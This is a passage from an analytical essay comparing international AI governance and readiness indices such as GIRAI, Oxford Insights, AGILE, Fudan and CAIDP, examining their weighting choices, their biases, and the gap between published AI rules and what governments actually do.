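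The definition of preparedness in the opening premise is where most of the disagreement lies. It takes for granted that the government will choose the right action and only has to get it done. The opposing argument starts from the possibility that it will choose wrongly:

1. Governments that use AI will make mistakes that nobody foresees.
2. A mistake continues until someone notices it, reports it and can force a change.
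3. The people who notice first are often outside the office that made the mistake, and the people inside have reasons to hide it.
4. Appeals, courts, auditors, regulators and a free press let outsiders force a change, and concentrated authority weakens all of them.
5. So a country with concentrated authority is worse prepared over time, even if it acts faster at first.

Australia's Robodebt scheme supports most of these premises. From 2015 the government automatically compared annual tax records with welfare payments and used the results to claim that hundreds of thousands of people owed it money. The method was unlawful. Recipients, journalists and lawyers exposed it, and the government abandoned it in late 2019 when it faced defeat in court. But correcting the error took about four years even with independent courts and a free press, so checks do not guarantee quick correction. An advocate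 of central authority could add that some checks protect incumbents rather than correct errors.

The two arguments are compatible to a degree. Speed matters most when the right action is obvious and delay does harm, as when a known flaw in a widely used system needs a patch. When central authorities cannot easily see the harm, as with a benefits algorithm that wrongly accuses people, checks matter most. An index builder who scores only speed treats the first kind of problem as typical.

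The United States divides authority between the federal government and the states, and divides federal authority among agencies for areas such as medicines, finance and transport. By the argument for concentration, the country should be badly prepared, because rules differ from state to state and Congress struggles to pass laws. For correcting errors, however, the division has uses, since one state can try a rule while others see how it works, and a bad rule does limited damage.

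GIRAI counts only frameworks that a national or federal government has issued and international ones that are binding at the national level. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI systems therefore cannot raise the US score, while the EU's AI Act counts for every member state in the index.

The United States, a federation, and China, a one-party state, scored almost the same on government policy, at 51.08 and 50.90. The United States finished 15 places higher, mainly because it did much better on enabling conditions. A federal structure doesn't prevent a high score either. Germany came 6th with help from EU law, and Brazil came 11th without that help and had the highest policy score outside Europe.

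Saudi Arabia ranked 6th of 193 countries in the United Nations' 2024 survey of online government services, and it has had a single authority for data and AI since 2019. If concentrated authority makes a country better prepared for AI, Saudi Arabia should be very well prepared. Its interior ministry's app, Absher, lets people renew documents and pay fines in minutes. The app became notorious because male guardians could also use it to control whether women travelled abroad, until a 2019 change in the law let adult women travel without permission. It worked well for both purposes. In Mann's terms, the state used its considerable infrastructural power to serve its despotic power, but a measure of digital services would capture only how well the app ran.

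GIRAI ranks Saudi Arabia 67th. The country scored 29.82 on government policy and 1.54 on civil society, and lost another 4% for a documented case of misuse. This is fairly strong evidence that GIRAI's state-centred weights don't reward control. A country needs published protections to do well on the policy pillar, and an efficient interior ministry doesn't provide them. Indices that count online services and deployments regardless of their purpose are more likely to reward control.

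### What happened when Oxford Insights scored responsible use

Oxford Insights once published both kinds of score side by side. *Government AI Readiness Index 2020* (Shearer, Stirling and Pasquarelli, 2020) still measured readiness to use AI in public services, but tripled the number of indicators to 33. It also added a separate Responsible Use Sub-Index, with nine indicators covering inclusivity, accountability, transparency and privacy, which were taken from the OECD's principles on AI.

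The results, as Global Government Forum's *USA tops AI readiness index* (2020) and Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Index 2020 published* (2020) reported them, were these:

| Country | Readiness (172 countries) | Responsible use (34 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 22 |
| Finland | 3 | 4 |
| Sweden | 5 | 5 |
| China | 19 | near the bottom |

Estonia came first for responsible use, followed by Norway and Luxembourg. Singapore, 6th for readiness, and Russia also did badly.

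The lists have different lengths, but the United States ranked first among all 172 countries, so it would also rank first among the 34. It therefore fell 23 places within the same group. China's fall is harder to measure. At least five of the 34 countries ranked above it for readiness, so its 19th place among 172 could be anywhere from 6th to 19th in the smaller group.

The table doesn't quite support the conclusion that readiness scores reward central control and responsible-use scores penalise it. The United States and the United Kingdom are not centralised surveillance states, yet they fell about as far as anyone. The main index lacked any strong measure of restraint, which a government can neglect with or without central control. Finland and Sweden hardly moved, so high capacity and responsible use can go together.

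China's rank of 19th in 2020 also counts against the suspicion that the index favoured central control. Digital Watch quoted the Oxford team's explanation that China was "making better use of its capabilities" than many countries with higher readiness scores. Because the index measured readiness and left out actual use, it presumably ranked China, a more centralised state, lower than an index of deployment would have.

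A separate sub-index is easily overlooked because newspapers report the main ranking. Richard Stirling, who ran Oxford Insights, urged governments to learn from Finland and Estonia on privacy and data protection, but the headline was that the United States had come first. Including responsible use in the main score would solve that problem, but strength in software or supercomputers could then make up for poor accountability. By 2024 accountability was an indicator in the main index, worth a sixtieth of the total.

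### A preparedness index that met its test

No one has yet checked whether countries with high AI readiness scores cope better with AI. The closest parallel is in public health, where the Global Health Security (GHS) Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, produced the index with Johns Hopkins University, and it came out in October 2019, weeks before COVID-19 appeared.

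The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, ahead of the United Kingdom with 77.9 and the Netherlands with 75.6. It later reported more cases and more deaths than any other country. Think Global Health, a magazine of the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that Vietnam, 50th on the index, was among the more successful countries early on. It concluded that a high rank didn't guarantee success and apparently wasn't needed for it.

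Researchers soon tested the pattern across countries. *The global health security index and joint external evaluation score* compared scores on the index and on the Joint External Evaluation, a similar assessment that the World Health Organization runs, with the time countries took to detect their first case and with deaths per million people. It found no useful relation with either. Several other articles reported that better-prepared countries had higher death rates. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, reexamined this literature and its claims about the index's validity.

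NTI's *Risky Business* replied that people had misread the American score. It said the main finding of 2019 was that health security was weak everywhere and no country was fully prepared. The average score was about 40, so the United States came first by having the most capacity in a badly prepared world. This is fair, but publishing a ranking invites people to read the top score as a good one.

Their other reply was that the early studies used bad data. Rich countries score well on the index, and they also have older populations and count their dead more completely, so their reported death rates look high. In 2023 a team from Brown University, the Gates Foundation and NTI tried to correct for both problems. They started from excess deaths, meaning deaths above what earlier trends predicted, and calculated a ratio for each country:

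comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected for a population of that age

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 excess deaths. One has an old population in which 1,250 would be expected, so its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.8. The other has a young population in which 500 would be expected, so its ratio is 2.0. The younger country has done far worse despite having the same raw count.

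On this measure, higher GHS scores went with lower mortality. NTI's *New study shows robust pandemic preparedness strongly linked to lower COVID-19 mortality* presented the result as a correction of the earlier finding that well-prepared countries had suffered most. The United States remained the main exception, with 62 countries having a lower ratio. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*, a summary from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, attributed the American result partly to the country's poor use of the tools it had.

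This result calls for caution, partly because NTI helped test its own index. The relation also did not hold when the team switched to excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. The index may have predicted mortality modestly, and the early claim of a reversed relation was probably an artefact of age and poor counting.

Stoto and colleagues (2023) defended the indices differently, arguing that a death total on a given date is too simple a measure of how well a country responded, and that the indices leave out political leadership and public trust, without which capacity goes unused. In their view the scores are still useful as lists of gaps for a government to fill, which would make a preparedness index more a record of capacity than a forecast.

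The factors that the indices don't score are the most relevant to central control. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found that preparedness indices had no meaningful association with infection rates. Countries with more trust in government, more trust between people and less corruption tended to have fewer infections. Vietnam, a one-party state, and New Zealand, a liberal democracy that ranked 35th on the GHS Index, both kept early deaths very low, so neither concentrated authority nor its absence explains success. Fast central action helped once governments knew what they faced, but before that, in January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about a new illness.

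An AI index built only from strategies, agencies and data systems would also fail to measure whether officials use what they have, whether people trust them, and whether warnings from below reach the top. Counting more strategies, agencies and data systems would not fill that gap. Adding points for speed and unified command would assume that the centre already understands the next problem.

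## Democracy, rights and global inclusion as scored values

Several publishers build into their scores a view of whom a government's AI policy should benefit, which measures of capacity and control leave open. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group in Washington, rewards governments that accept human rights agreements and let the public take part in policy. GIRAI's team rewards much the same things, along with democratic institutions. Research groups in Beijing and Shanghai give points for governance tools, international participation and help for poorer countries. GIRAI ranks China 42nd of 135, while the Beijing and Shanghai groups rank it first and second of 40.

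### Rights agreements as the standard

CAIDP has published its AI and Democratic Values Index since 2021, and coverage has grown from 30 countries to 90. The group's founder, Marc Rotenberg, presented the 2026 edition in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026). That edition sorts countries into five tiers, with Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Tier I, the United States in Tier III, and China, India and Russia in Tier IV.

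Each of the twelve questions is worth at most one point, or 8.3% of the total. Four ask whether a government has endorsed an international text: the OECD's AI principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and guidance on AI from privacy regulators. A government could therefore earn a third of the points by endorsing texts. Most of the others ask whether it has put such texts into effect, lets the public take part in AI policy and read the relevant documents, has an independent AI agency, and requires transparency about algorithms.

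The Universal Declaration probably does little to separate countries, because nearly every government accepts it in principle. The treaty separates them more. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and Rotenberg counts 45 countries that have signed or ratified it. Eleven states outside the Council took part in the negotiations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members, with none from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Any country may now sign the treaty, but most African and Asian governments had no part in writing it.

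CAIDP helped draft the treaty and campaigns for it. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) lists global support for the treaty first among the group's policy recommendations, which also include algorithmic transparency. To some extent, then, CAIDP scores governments on whether they take its advice. It is open about this, and an advocate can still accurately record whether a country has signed. A critic would instead object to making the treaty one of the twelve criteria.

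Rotenberg says a country that excludes civil society cannot reach Tier I. If CAIDP enforces this rule, no other strength can compensate for that exclusion. In GIRAI, by contrast, civil society accounts for only a tenth of the score.

CAIDP seems to give more weight to what a law protects than to whether a country has one. China has binding AI rules, but Rotenberg sums them up as state control, content moderation and limited transparency. Canada is in Tier I although its Parliament never passed the AI bill, and Rotenberg credits its privacy law, its directive on automated government decisions, and its strong civil society. India holds competitive elections and China and Russia do not, yet CAIDP places India beside them, which suggests that it is scoring AI policy rather than the type of regime.

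Rotenberg attributes the American fall to Tier III to the Trump administration's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and its retreat from international commitments. Whitford (2026) suggested in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* that state legislatures may have stopped the country from falling further. GIRAI's team excludes state laws, so these laws may help the country on one rights index but do not affect its score on the other.

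GIRAI's human rights standard draws on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in 2021. Unlike CAIDP, GIRAI also scores the political system around AI policy. Its enabling conditions include the rule of law and egalitarian democracy, meaning how equally social groups share rights, resources and access to power. A government can rewrite its AI policy within a year, but raising its egalitarian democracy score takes much longer. Including both measures is based on the view that AI rules protect people only where courts and citizens can enforce them. These conditions are the main reason China scores below the United States in GIRAI.

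### Governance that matches development

*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, by a Beijing team (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), adopts the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". Taken literally, this means that the more AI a country has, the more governance it needs. But the first of AGILE's four pillars rewards AI development itself, so a country with more AI scores higher whether or not its governance has kept up. The first edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), acknowledged that AI development partly explained why China and India scored so well for their income.

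The governance effectiveness pillar includes public trust in AI, gender balance among researchers, the release of open models and datasets, and the amount of research on AI governance. In 2024, China scored 82 on it and India 66, the two highest scores of the 14 countries. In the 2025 data, public awareness of AI, trust in it and optimism about it tended to be higher in poorer countries.

Public trust in AI may not show that governance works. People may trust AI because their government regulates it well, because they expect it to make them richer, or because they seldom hear about its failures. Someone who values public scrutiny could see a wary public as a good sign.

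The United States led China by 72.3 to 68.5 in the 2024 edition, but China led by 0.2 points in 2025. Zeng and colleagues say the American score fell mainly because of a more lenient trend in AI legislation, citing the repeal of the Biden order. They say China's policies were more consistent and stable. This scoring rewards governments for having national rules and keeping them. An official who thought the order a needless burden would count its repeal as an improvement in governance.

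Some of the four-point swing may be because the team also covered more countries and increased the number of indicators from 39 to 43. China's lead is too small to mean much in any case.

The same group published a Global Index for AI Safety in 2025. It scores countries on governance tools, international participation and preparation for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Zeng has also graded AI developers on safety for the Future of Life Institute. GIRAI's researchers have other priorities. Adams and colleagues complain that governments treat safety as a technical problem and neglect harms to people. A ministry can work on both concerns, but its staff is limited, and an index's choice of indicators implies which problem should come first.

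### Sharing AI with poorer countries

In July 2026 the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai released an index built around the interests of the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its English summary, *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, ranks the United States first of 40 economies with 77.5 points, China second with 71.4 and France third with 57.6. The mean score is 39.3.

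The full text, by Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), is in Chinese. They give equal weight to four dimensions:

score = (capability + responsibility + inclusiveness + sustainability) / 4

The United States leads on capability, with 95.9. China comes first on inclusiveness with 75.1, against 60.4 for the United States. Gao and colleagues divide inclusiveness into three equal groups of indicators:

| Group | Indicators | Weight of each within inclusiveness | China is first on |
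|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Gender balance among researchers; access to AI for vulnerable groups; languages that flagship models support | 11.1% | none of the three |
| Access | Number of open-weight models; openness of licences; multilingual ability of main models; cost of use | 8.3% | open-weight models, multilingual ability |
| Aid | Finance for digital infrastructure in the Global South; untied share of aid; share of promised money paid out | 11.1% | infrastructure finance |

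Chinese developers release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while the leading American companies sell access to their strongest models and keep the weights private. The team scales every indicator by min-max, which gives the leading country 100. China's three first places are therefore worth 27.8 points (8.3 + 8.3 + 11.1, summed before rounding), more than a third of its inclusiveness score.

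Each of the three is defensible, since a clinic in a poor country may find a free model more useful than a better one it cannot afford. All three also match what China supplies. Someone worried about misuse could instead mark open weights down, because a developer cannot recall a model after release or stop users from removing its safeguards.

The aid indicators are weaker. Infrastructure finance is measured as a total, which favours large economies, and it includes loans that the recipients must repay. The figures for untied aid and for payment of promised money come from OECD databases that China does not report to. Gao and colleagues fill gaps with k-nearest neighbours, which estimates a missing figure from the countries most similar on other indicators. They do not list these estimates, so a reader cannot tell how much of China's aid score is estimated.

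Gao and colleagues also seem to confuse untied aid with aid that has no political conditions. In OECD statistics, aid is untied if the recipient may buy goods and services from any country, but in discussing this indicator they say that China is known for attaching no political conditions. A lender can ignore how a government treats its opponents and still require it to hire the lender's companies. China's Export-Import Bank, for example, typically requires borrowers on its concessional loans to buy at least half of what they need from China.

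The team's concern with the Global South extends beyond inclusiveness. Capability includes the number of southern countries that a nation's cloud companies serve, and responsibility includes leading multilateral initiatives for the South and writing papers with southern researchers. Together with the three aid indicators, these make up exactly a sixth of the total score:

1/48 + 1/32 + 1/32 + 3 × 1/36 = 1/6

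Nearly all of that sixth rewards what countries do for the Global South rather than measuring how people there are faring. Indonesia and Brazil can earn little for financing other countries' networks, because they more often receive such financing than provide it. Most of the aid points therefore go to donors, even though the index is in the name of the Global South.

Other choices favour large countries in general. Gao and colleagues multiply the survey rate for AI skills by population to get a headcount, and China comes first. They treat investment similarly, and they measure renewable energy partly by total installed capacity, where China also leads. If they had used rates throughout, small countries with skilled populations and clean grids would have done better.

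China also leads the group of trustworthiness indicators. One of these is the number of AI incidents in the OECD's database, where fewer is better. The OECD collects its incidents from news reports, so a country with an aggressive press will tend to look less safe than one where editors avoid embarrassing stories. Another indicator is the governance score from Oxford Insights, on which China did well. None of the 37 indicators directly measures elections, press freedom or the independence of courts.

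The inclusiveness dimension does not, however, explain why China ranks second. Without it, the averages of the other three would be:

United States: (4 × 77.5 − 60.4) / 3 = 83.2

China: (4 × 71.4 − 75.1) / 3 = 70.2

France could overtake China on this calculation only if France's inclusiveness score were below 20, and Gao and colleagues place it among the stronger countries on that dimension. So China would stay second, but the American lead would grow from 6.1 points to 13. For China to come first, inclusiveness would have to make up about 47% of the total, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally. The choice of indicators makes China look like a close rival to the United States on governance and lets it lead one dimension, but it doesn't change which countries rank first and second.

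### Six results for the same two countries

| Index and edition | Made in | United States | China | Countries | Value that most drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Government AI Readiness Index*, 2025 | United Kingdom | 1 | 8 | 195 | Ability to build AI, half of the score |
| Stanford vibrancy tool, 2024 | United States | 1 | 2 | 36 | Volume of research, models and investment |
| GIRAI, 2026 | South Africa | 27 | 42 | 135 | Rights backed by law and independent institutions |
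| AGILE, 2025 | China | 2 | 1 | 40 | National AI rules that stay in place |
| Fudan index, 2026 | China | 1 | 2 | 40 | Capability for the United States; even scores and sharing abroad for China |
| AI and Democratic Values Index, 2026 | United States | Tier III of V | Tier IV of V | 90 | Rights agreements and public participation |

The United States is ahead of China in five of the six indices, including one of the two Chinese ones. Publishers disagree much more about how both compare with other countries. Both tend to be near the top of the indices that reward building AI, but the leaders on the two rights indices are mostly European countries, Canada and Japan, which build less AI.

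The different lengths of the lists limit the comparison, and China's GIRAI rank is loose, since the auditors' recalculations moved it a long way.

### The argument from authorship

Chinese researchers with state funding published two of these indices, and China came first and second. The obvious inference is that they rigged the results, or at least leaned on them. The argument runs roughly like this:

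1. People with an interest in a country's success designed the index.
2. That country did well on it.
3. So the index is biased in the country's favour.

China's national science programme and Beijing's municipal science commission paid for AGILE's 2025 edition. China Daily reported that the central and Shanghai governments back the Fudan centre (*Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). Gao and colleagues open their report with a line from Xi Jinping and say that their framework closely matches the AI governance ideas that China advocates.

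Some Western indices also give high ranks to the countries of their makers or funders. Stanford's researchers put the United States first. The United Kingdom came 4th in the first edition of GIRAI, which Britain's foreign ministry helps fund, along with Canadian bodies and the Inter-American Development Bank. Anyone who rejects AGILE for this reason should also reject GIRAI and Stanford's tool.

Not every index favors its publisher's country. GIRAI's publisher is South African, and South Africa ranks 77th. CAIDP, an American group, moved the United States down to Tier III. AGILE's 2024 and 2025 editions had the same lead author and the same national grant. The 2024 edition ranked the United States first, and the 2025 edition found that France, Japan and South Korea, not China, participated most in international AI governance. China's AI innovation index, published by a state institute, also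 puts the United States well ahead.

The flaw in the inference is that a good result is weak evidence of bias if an honest index would have produced it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that an index is biased towards China or honest. Suppose also that a biased index of AI strength would put China in the top two 95% of the time and an honest one 90% of the time. After seeing China in the top two, the chance that the index is biased is

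0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

so the result has told the reader almost nothing. Tortoise in Britain and Stanford in the United States both rank China second, which suggests that the second figure should indeed be high.

If an honest governance index put China in the top two only 20% of the time, the same calculation would give 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83%. But the 20% depends on what an honest person would count as good governance. Someone who starts from GIRAI's idea of governance would choose a lower figure than someone who starts from Fudan's. The calculation cannot settle a dispute about values, because each side would choose the figure according to its own values.

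A more useful criticism identifies choices that the makers' own stated aims don't justify. Gao and colleagues set out to measure the quality of aid, but their confusion about untied aid led them to describe something else. They also multiply skills by population, although they say that governance quality is separate from economic size. CAIDP's treaty question fits its aim of promoting rights, but its choice of a treaty it helped to write deserves an explanation. None of these criticisms depends on the author's nationality.

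An index's origin is still a clue about where to look for political assumptions. A researcher at a Chinese state institute would probably find it hard to publish an index that scored press freedom, and an advocacy group would find it awkward to drop a treaty it had campaigned for. Such pressure affects which indicators are included, so checking the arithmetic will not reveal it. The Fudan index can be criticized for omitting civil liberties whether the omission came from conviction or caution.

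### Agreed rights and neglected needs

CAIDP defends its standard on the grounds that governments have already accepted it. Yoder and Randolph (2025), in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, point to near-global consensus on principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored a 2024 United Nations resolution that called for AI to respect human rights. On this view, scoring China on rights holds it to a commitment it has already made and does not impose Western values.

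The defence works well for the United Nations resolution and the UNESCO Recommendation, but less well for the Council of Europe treaty, which most countries have not signed. Agreement on a principle also does not settle how many points it should carry. A government could sincerely accept both human rights and the right to development and still think that CAIDP weights them wrongly.

Gao and colleagues argue that existing indices reflect the outlook of rich countries, which lead on capability and so rank others by it. They say the pressing question for most of the world's people is whether they can get and afford AI at all. Zhao Houlin, who co-chairs the Fudan centre's advisory board and used to run the International Telecommunication Union, told the launch forum that some 2.2 billion people are still offline. In *The Differentiated Global South*, also from Fudan, Cai and Guan (2026) propose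 making the provision of capacity part of the governance system.

This view also has support outside China. Schwab and colleagues note that many governments outside the United States and China care more about a fair share of AI's benefits than about its risks. In a foreword to GIRAI's 2026 edition, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme writes that in many places failures to carry out AI policy are "development gaps". In another foreword, the foundation president Vilas Dhar argues that poorer countries lack the bargaining power to regulate technology they depend on. Where a policy covered one of GIRAI's topics, it was binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. If Dhar is right, an index that gives extra points for binding law partly penalizes countries for being poor.

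Gao and colleagues at Fudan overstate how neglected these concerns are. Their two main examples of existing work are Stanford's tool and AGILE, and they don't discuss GIRAI, which has dimensions called "Inclusion and Diversity" and "Ethics and Sustainability". In GIRAI, Adams and colleagues also score whether governments support AI in local languages. Gao and colleagues do add help across borders, which earlier indices mostly left out.

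China's claim to represent the Global South is disputed there too. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports a joint statement by two civil society coalitions objecting that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI and control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The coalitions want more access, but not on terms that leave poorer countries dependent on the US or China.

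Rights and access often go together, as when a public service offers its AI system in a minority language and lets users appeal its decisions. The two can also conflict. Suppose a government borrows from abroad to build a network that brings rural clinics online and also connects police cameras that use face recognition. The lender would gain points for infrastructure finance in the Fudan index. If GIRAI's researchers documented mass surveillance on the network, the borrower would lose 4% of its score.

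## Published rules and actual practice as evidence

Governance indices award most of their points for documents such as laws, strategies and signed treaties. A law may require an official to check every decision that a benefits algorithm makes. The official may read each file or approve hundreds a day unread, and index makers can't tell which from the text of the law. They therefore have to decide how much weight to give a document when they can't see whether people follow it.

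Before a published rule affects people, the government has to carry it out, for example by setting up an inspectorate or training staff. GIRAI's team scores the rules and some of this work. Adeleke and colleagues state that they do not assess whether the measures achieve their purpose or how AI systems affect people's rights.

### What a binding law is worth

A country can earn 22 points on each of GIRAI's 17 policy topics, up to 16 for its documents and up to 6 for government initiatives. The type of document matters most. The points appear to work as follows:

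| Document | Points for its type | Most it can earn | With three initiatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law or regulation | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Non-binding law or regulation | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Binding policy, strategy or white paper | 11 | 15 | 21 |
| Non-binding policy, strategy or white paper | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Guideline | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Draft | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Any document can earn one point for applying across sectors and up to one more for covering the aspects of the topic on the team's list. Documents ranked above guidelines can earn another point if the government consulted stakeholders, and up to one more for practical provisions such as a responsible body or a monitoring plan.

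A binding document scores one point more than a non-binding document of the same type, and a binding law scores two points more than a non-binding strategy. Gaining those two points on all 17 topics would raise a government's final score by about 5.5 points out of 100 (2/22 × 0.6 × 100). An initiative also adds two points, even if it is only a workshop. A government with an excellent non-binding strategy and one workshop per topic would therefore get the same score as a government with excellent binding laws that it had not begun to carry out.

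Someone harmed by an algorithm can usually rely on a binding law in court but not on a strategy, so a human rights lawyer might want a much wider gap between the scores for the two. The narrow gap helps countries that govern by guidance, including most of the Global South. A document's legal status is also an imperfect guide to its force. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, point out that Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure, with no penalties for private companies.

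The EU's AI Act shows how far law can precede practice. GIRAI's team accepted the Act and two other EU regulations as binding rules on ten topics. The Act alone accounts for 51 of the 76 cases worldwide in which countries gained enforceable rules between the two editions. Data collection closed in September 2025, before many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems applied. Prabhakar and colleagues note that a 2026 regulation has since changed the timetable for several of these duties.

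When a country has two documents on a topic, the team averages their scores, assuming the documents complement each other. Oddly, a government with a perfect binding law (16) drops to 12.5 if it also issues a perfect guideline (9) and researchers record both. But if the law covers only the state, it scores 8 on its own because the team halves the score of a single document with partial reach. Adding the same guideline raises that score to 12.5.

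### Evidence that someone acted

When a country has an active framework on a topic, GIRAI's researchers also look for government action on that topic. Adams and colleagues report that they found such action in 55% of these cases worldwide and 45% in the Global South. The South and North contribute similar numbers of cases, so the Northern figure must be near 65%.

The share of countries that act on their frameworks varies by topic. Of the 55 countries with a framework on gender and AI, 24 showed any sign of carrying it out. For children's rights the figure was 27 of 55, and for AI-driven misinformation and violence it was 29 of 49. More countries have frameworks on transparency than on any other topic, but researchers found no action on 60% of them.

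These figures could be too high, because a single training course counts as implementation, or too low, because only public actions count. A regulator that inspects companies without publicizing it might get no credit, while a ministry that issues a press release about a seminar would, so the measure of practice is partly a measure of publishing.

In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar praises it for asking whether frameworks reach people, "not simply whether they exist on paper". The scoring only partly supports this praise because it gives more weight to frameworks than to initiatives. A government with perfect laws and no initiatives would earn 16 of the 22 points on every topic, or 73%, while one with three working programmes on every topic and no framework would earn 27%. Adams and colleagues found that many frameworks lead to no visible action, which is a reason to move points from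 documents to initiatives, provided the team also stopped scoring a workshop the same as an oversight body.

Rich countries also have a gap between published strategy and practice. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, nearly all member countries have a strategy for AI in government, and 32 of 36 report training programmes to support it. Only 13 train officials to use AI in public services.

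### Four perfect scores

Oxford Insights gave Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom 100 out of 100 for policy capacity. Iida and colleagues define the pillar as the extent to which a government "can design and implement effective AI policies" that fit a clear national vision. The same governments look much less alike on the other pillars:

| Country | Overall rank | Policy capacity | Governance | Public sector adoption | AI infrastructure |
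|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 100 | 92.27 | 68.93 | 72.49 |
| Australia | 9 | 100 | 79.04 | 82.67 | 70.02 |
| Serbia | 40 | 100 | 78.64 | 83.92 | 52.75 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100 | 67.50 | 60.07 | 47.71 |
| Switzerland | 26 | 39 | 89.20 | 73.93 | 68.97 |

The scores on this pillar look like the results of a checklist. All but three of the 195 are multiples of half a point. The United States, China, Canada, Chile and Denmark tie at 92.5, and eighteen countries have exactly 0. A score of 100 probably means that a government met every item on the list, so the pillar cannot distinguish between governments that did. Egypt published a second national strategy in early 2025 with a target of more than 250 AI companies by 2030. A checklist can record the strategy in 2025, but nobody can know until 2030 whether the government delivered it.

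Switzerland's score of 39 is harder to believe as a measure of ability. The Swiss government has preferred to deal with AI through existing laws, sector by sector, which probably explains much of the low score. The score is not good evidence that Swiss officials are worse at carrying out policy than Egyptian ones. Although the pillar makes up only about a tenth of the total, a score of 100 would move Switzerland from 26th to 14th.

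The pillar's name presents a record of plans and commitments as a measure of competence. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* accepted that reading and called it significant that Egypt had outpaced Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have invested heavily in policy and its implementation. The tie would have been unremarkable under a plainer label, such as "published AI strategy and commitments".

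Iida and colleagues recognize that plans and practice differ, and write that many places still lack dedicated funding for AI strategies. They found that 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa had committed in their strategies to monitoring risks, but only four had set out a detailed method for assessing them.

### Whose work leaves a record

Scoring documents helps governments that publish a lot, especially where index makers look. *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the 2022 Oxford index, which took its open data indicator from a source that covered 109 countries, only 23 of them African. Countries without data received a 0 instead of "not available", so governments lost points for gaps in someone else's survey.

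Diallo and colleagues also found errors in how the indices treated documents that did exist. In 2021 Stanford's researchers listed Kenya and Tunisia as the only African countries to have announced AI strategies, although Mauritius had published one in 2018. Stanford had corrected the list by 2023. Mauritius scored fairly well on Oxford's data and infrastructure pillar, but Diallo and colleagues found weaknesses in its data laws that the score did not reflect.

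Levy Yeyati calls this the "data availability trap", in which index makers measure what is easy to measure. He says that countries with good statistics and documents in English look readier for everything, and that Uruguay and Brazil get too little credit because much of their work on digital government is in Spanish or Portuguese. He also reports anecdotally that some Latin American governments have published strategies in English, with negligible budgets, to be noticed by index makers.

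GIRAI's team tries to avoid the language problem by recruiting researchers in each country who read sources in the original language. The questionnaires, guidance and correspondence with reviewers are still in English, so a researcher in Montevideo has to explain a law written in Spanish to a reviewer who may not be able to read it. Even so, Chile and Uruguay rank 14th and 22nd of 135 in GIRAI, compared with 50th and 55th of 195 in the Oxford index. The difference fits Levy Yeyati's complaint, although the two indices also use different questions.

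His statistics fit the language explanation less well. He estimated that, after allowing for income per head, Latin American and Caribbean countries scored 9.0 points below others on the Oxford index and 12.7 points below on GIRAI's first edition, which also relied on researchers within each country. If English were the main cause, the gap should have been smaller on GIRAI. Either the region does lag, or the bias lies in what the indices count.

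Levy Yeyati suspects the latter, because index makers look for formal research spending, patents and published strategies. His examples of innovation that they miss are Kenya's mobile money system, AI services for Indian farmers, community health technology in Brazil, and Nigerian financial start-ups. The Indian and Brazilian examples fit his argument better than the other two. Kenya's M-Pesa, which began in 2007 as a way to send money by text message, was a great success but not AI. A large phone company runs it, and Nigeria's start-ups attract venture capital, so both are formal businesses. He does not estimate how much any country's score would change if an index included his examples, so the bias he describes is plausible but its size is unknown.

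*Rethinking AI Readiness* (2025) uses the case of Argentina to argue that the usual indicators are static and leave out how a country's institutions developed.

The *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, from CEPAL, the United Nations' economic commission for the region, puts Chile, Brazil and Uruguay in its top group, with more than 60 points out of 100. A 2026 study in *AI & Society* argues that the index has an "epistemic readiness gap", where "epistemic" refers to knowledge and to whose knowledge counts. According to *The epistemic readiness gap*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, ILIA's indicators mostly record material and institutional preparedness, such as infrastructure, talent and formal rules. They give much less information about which languages AI systems support, whether people can contest a system's output, and whether communities control data about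 themselves.

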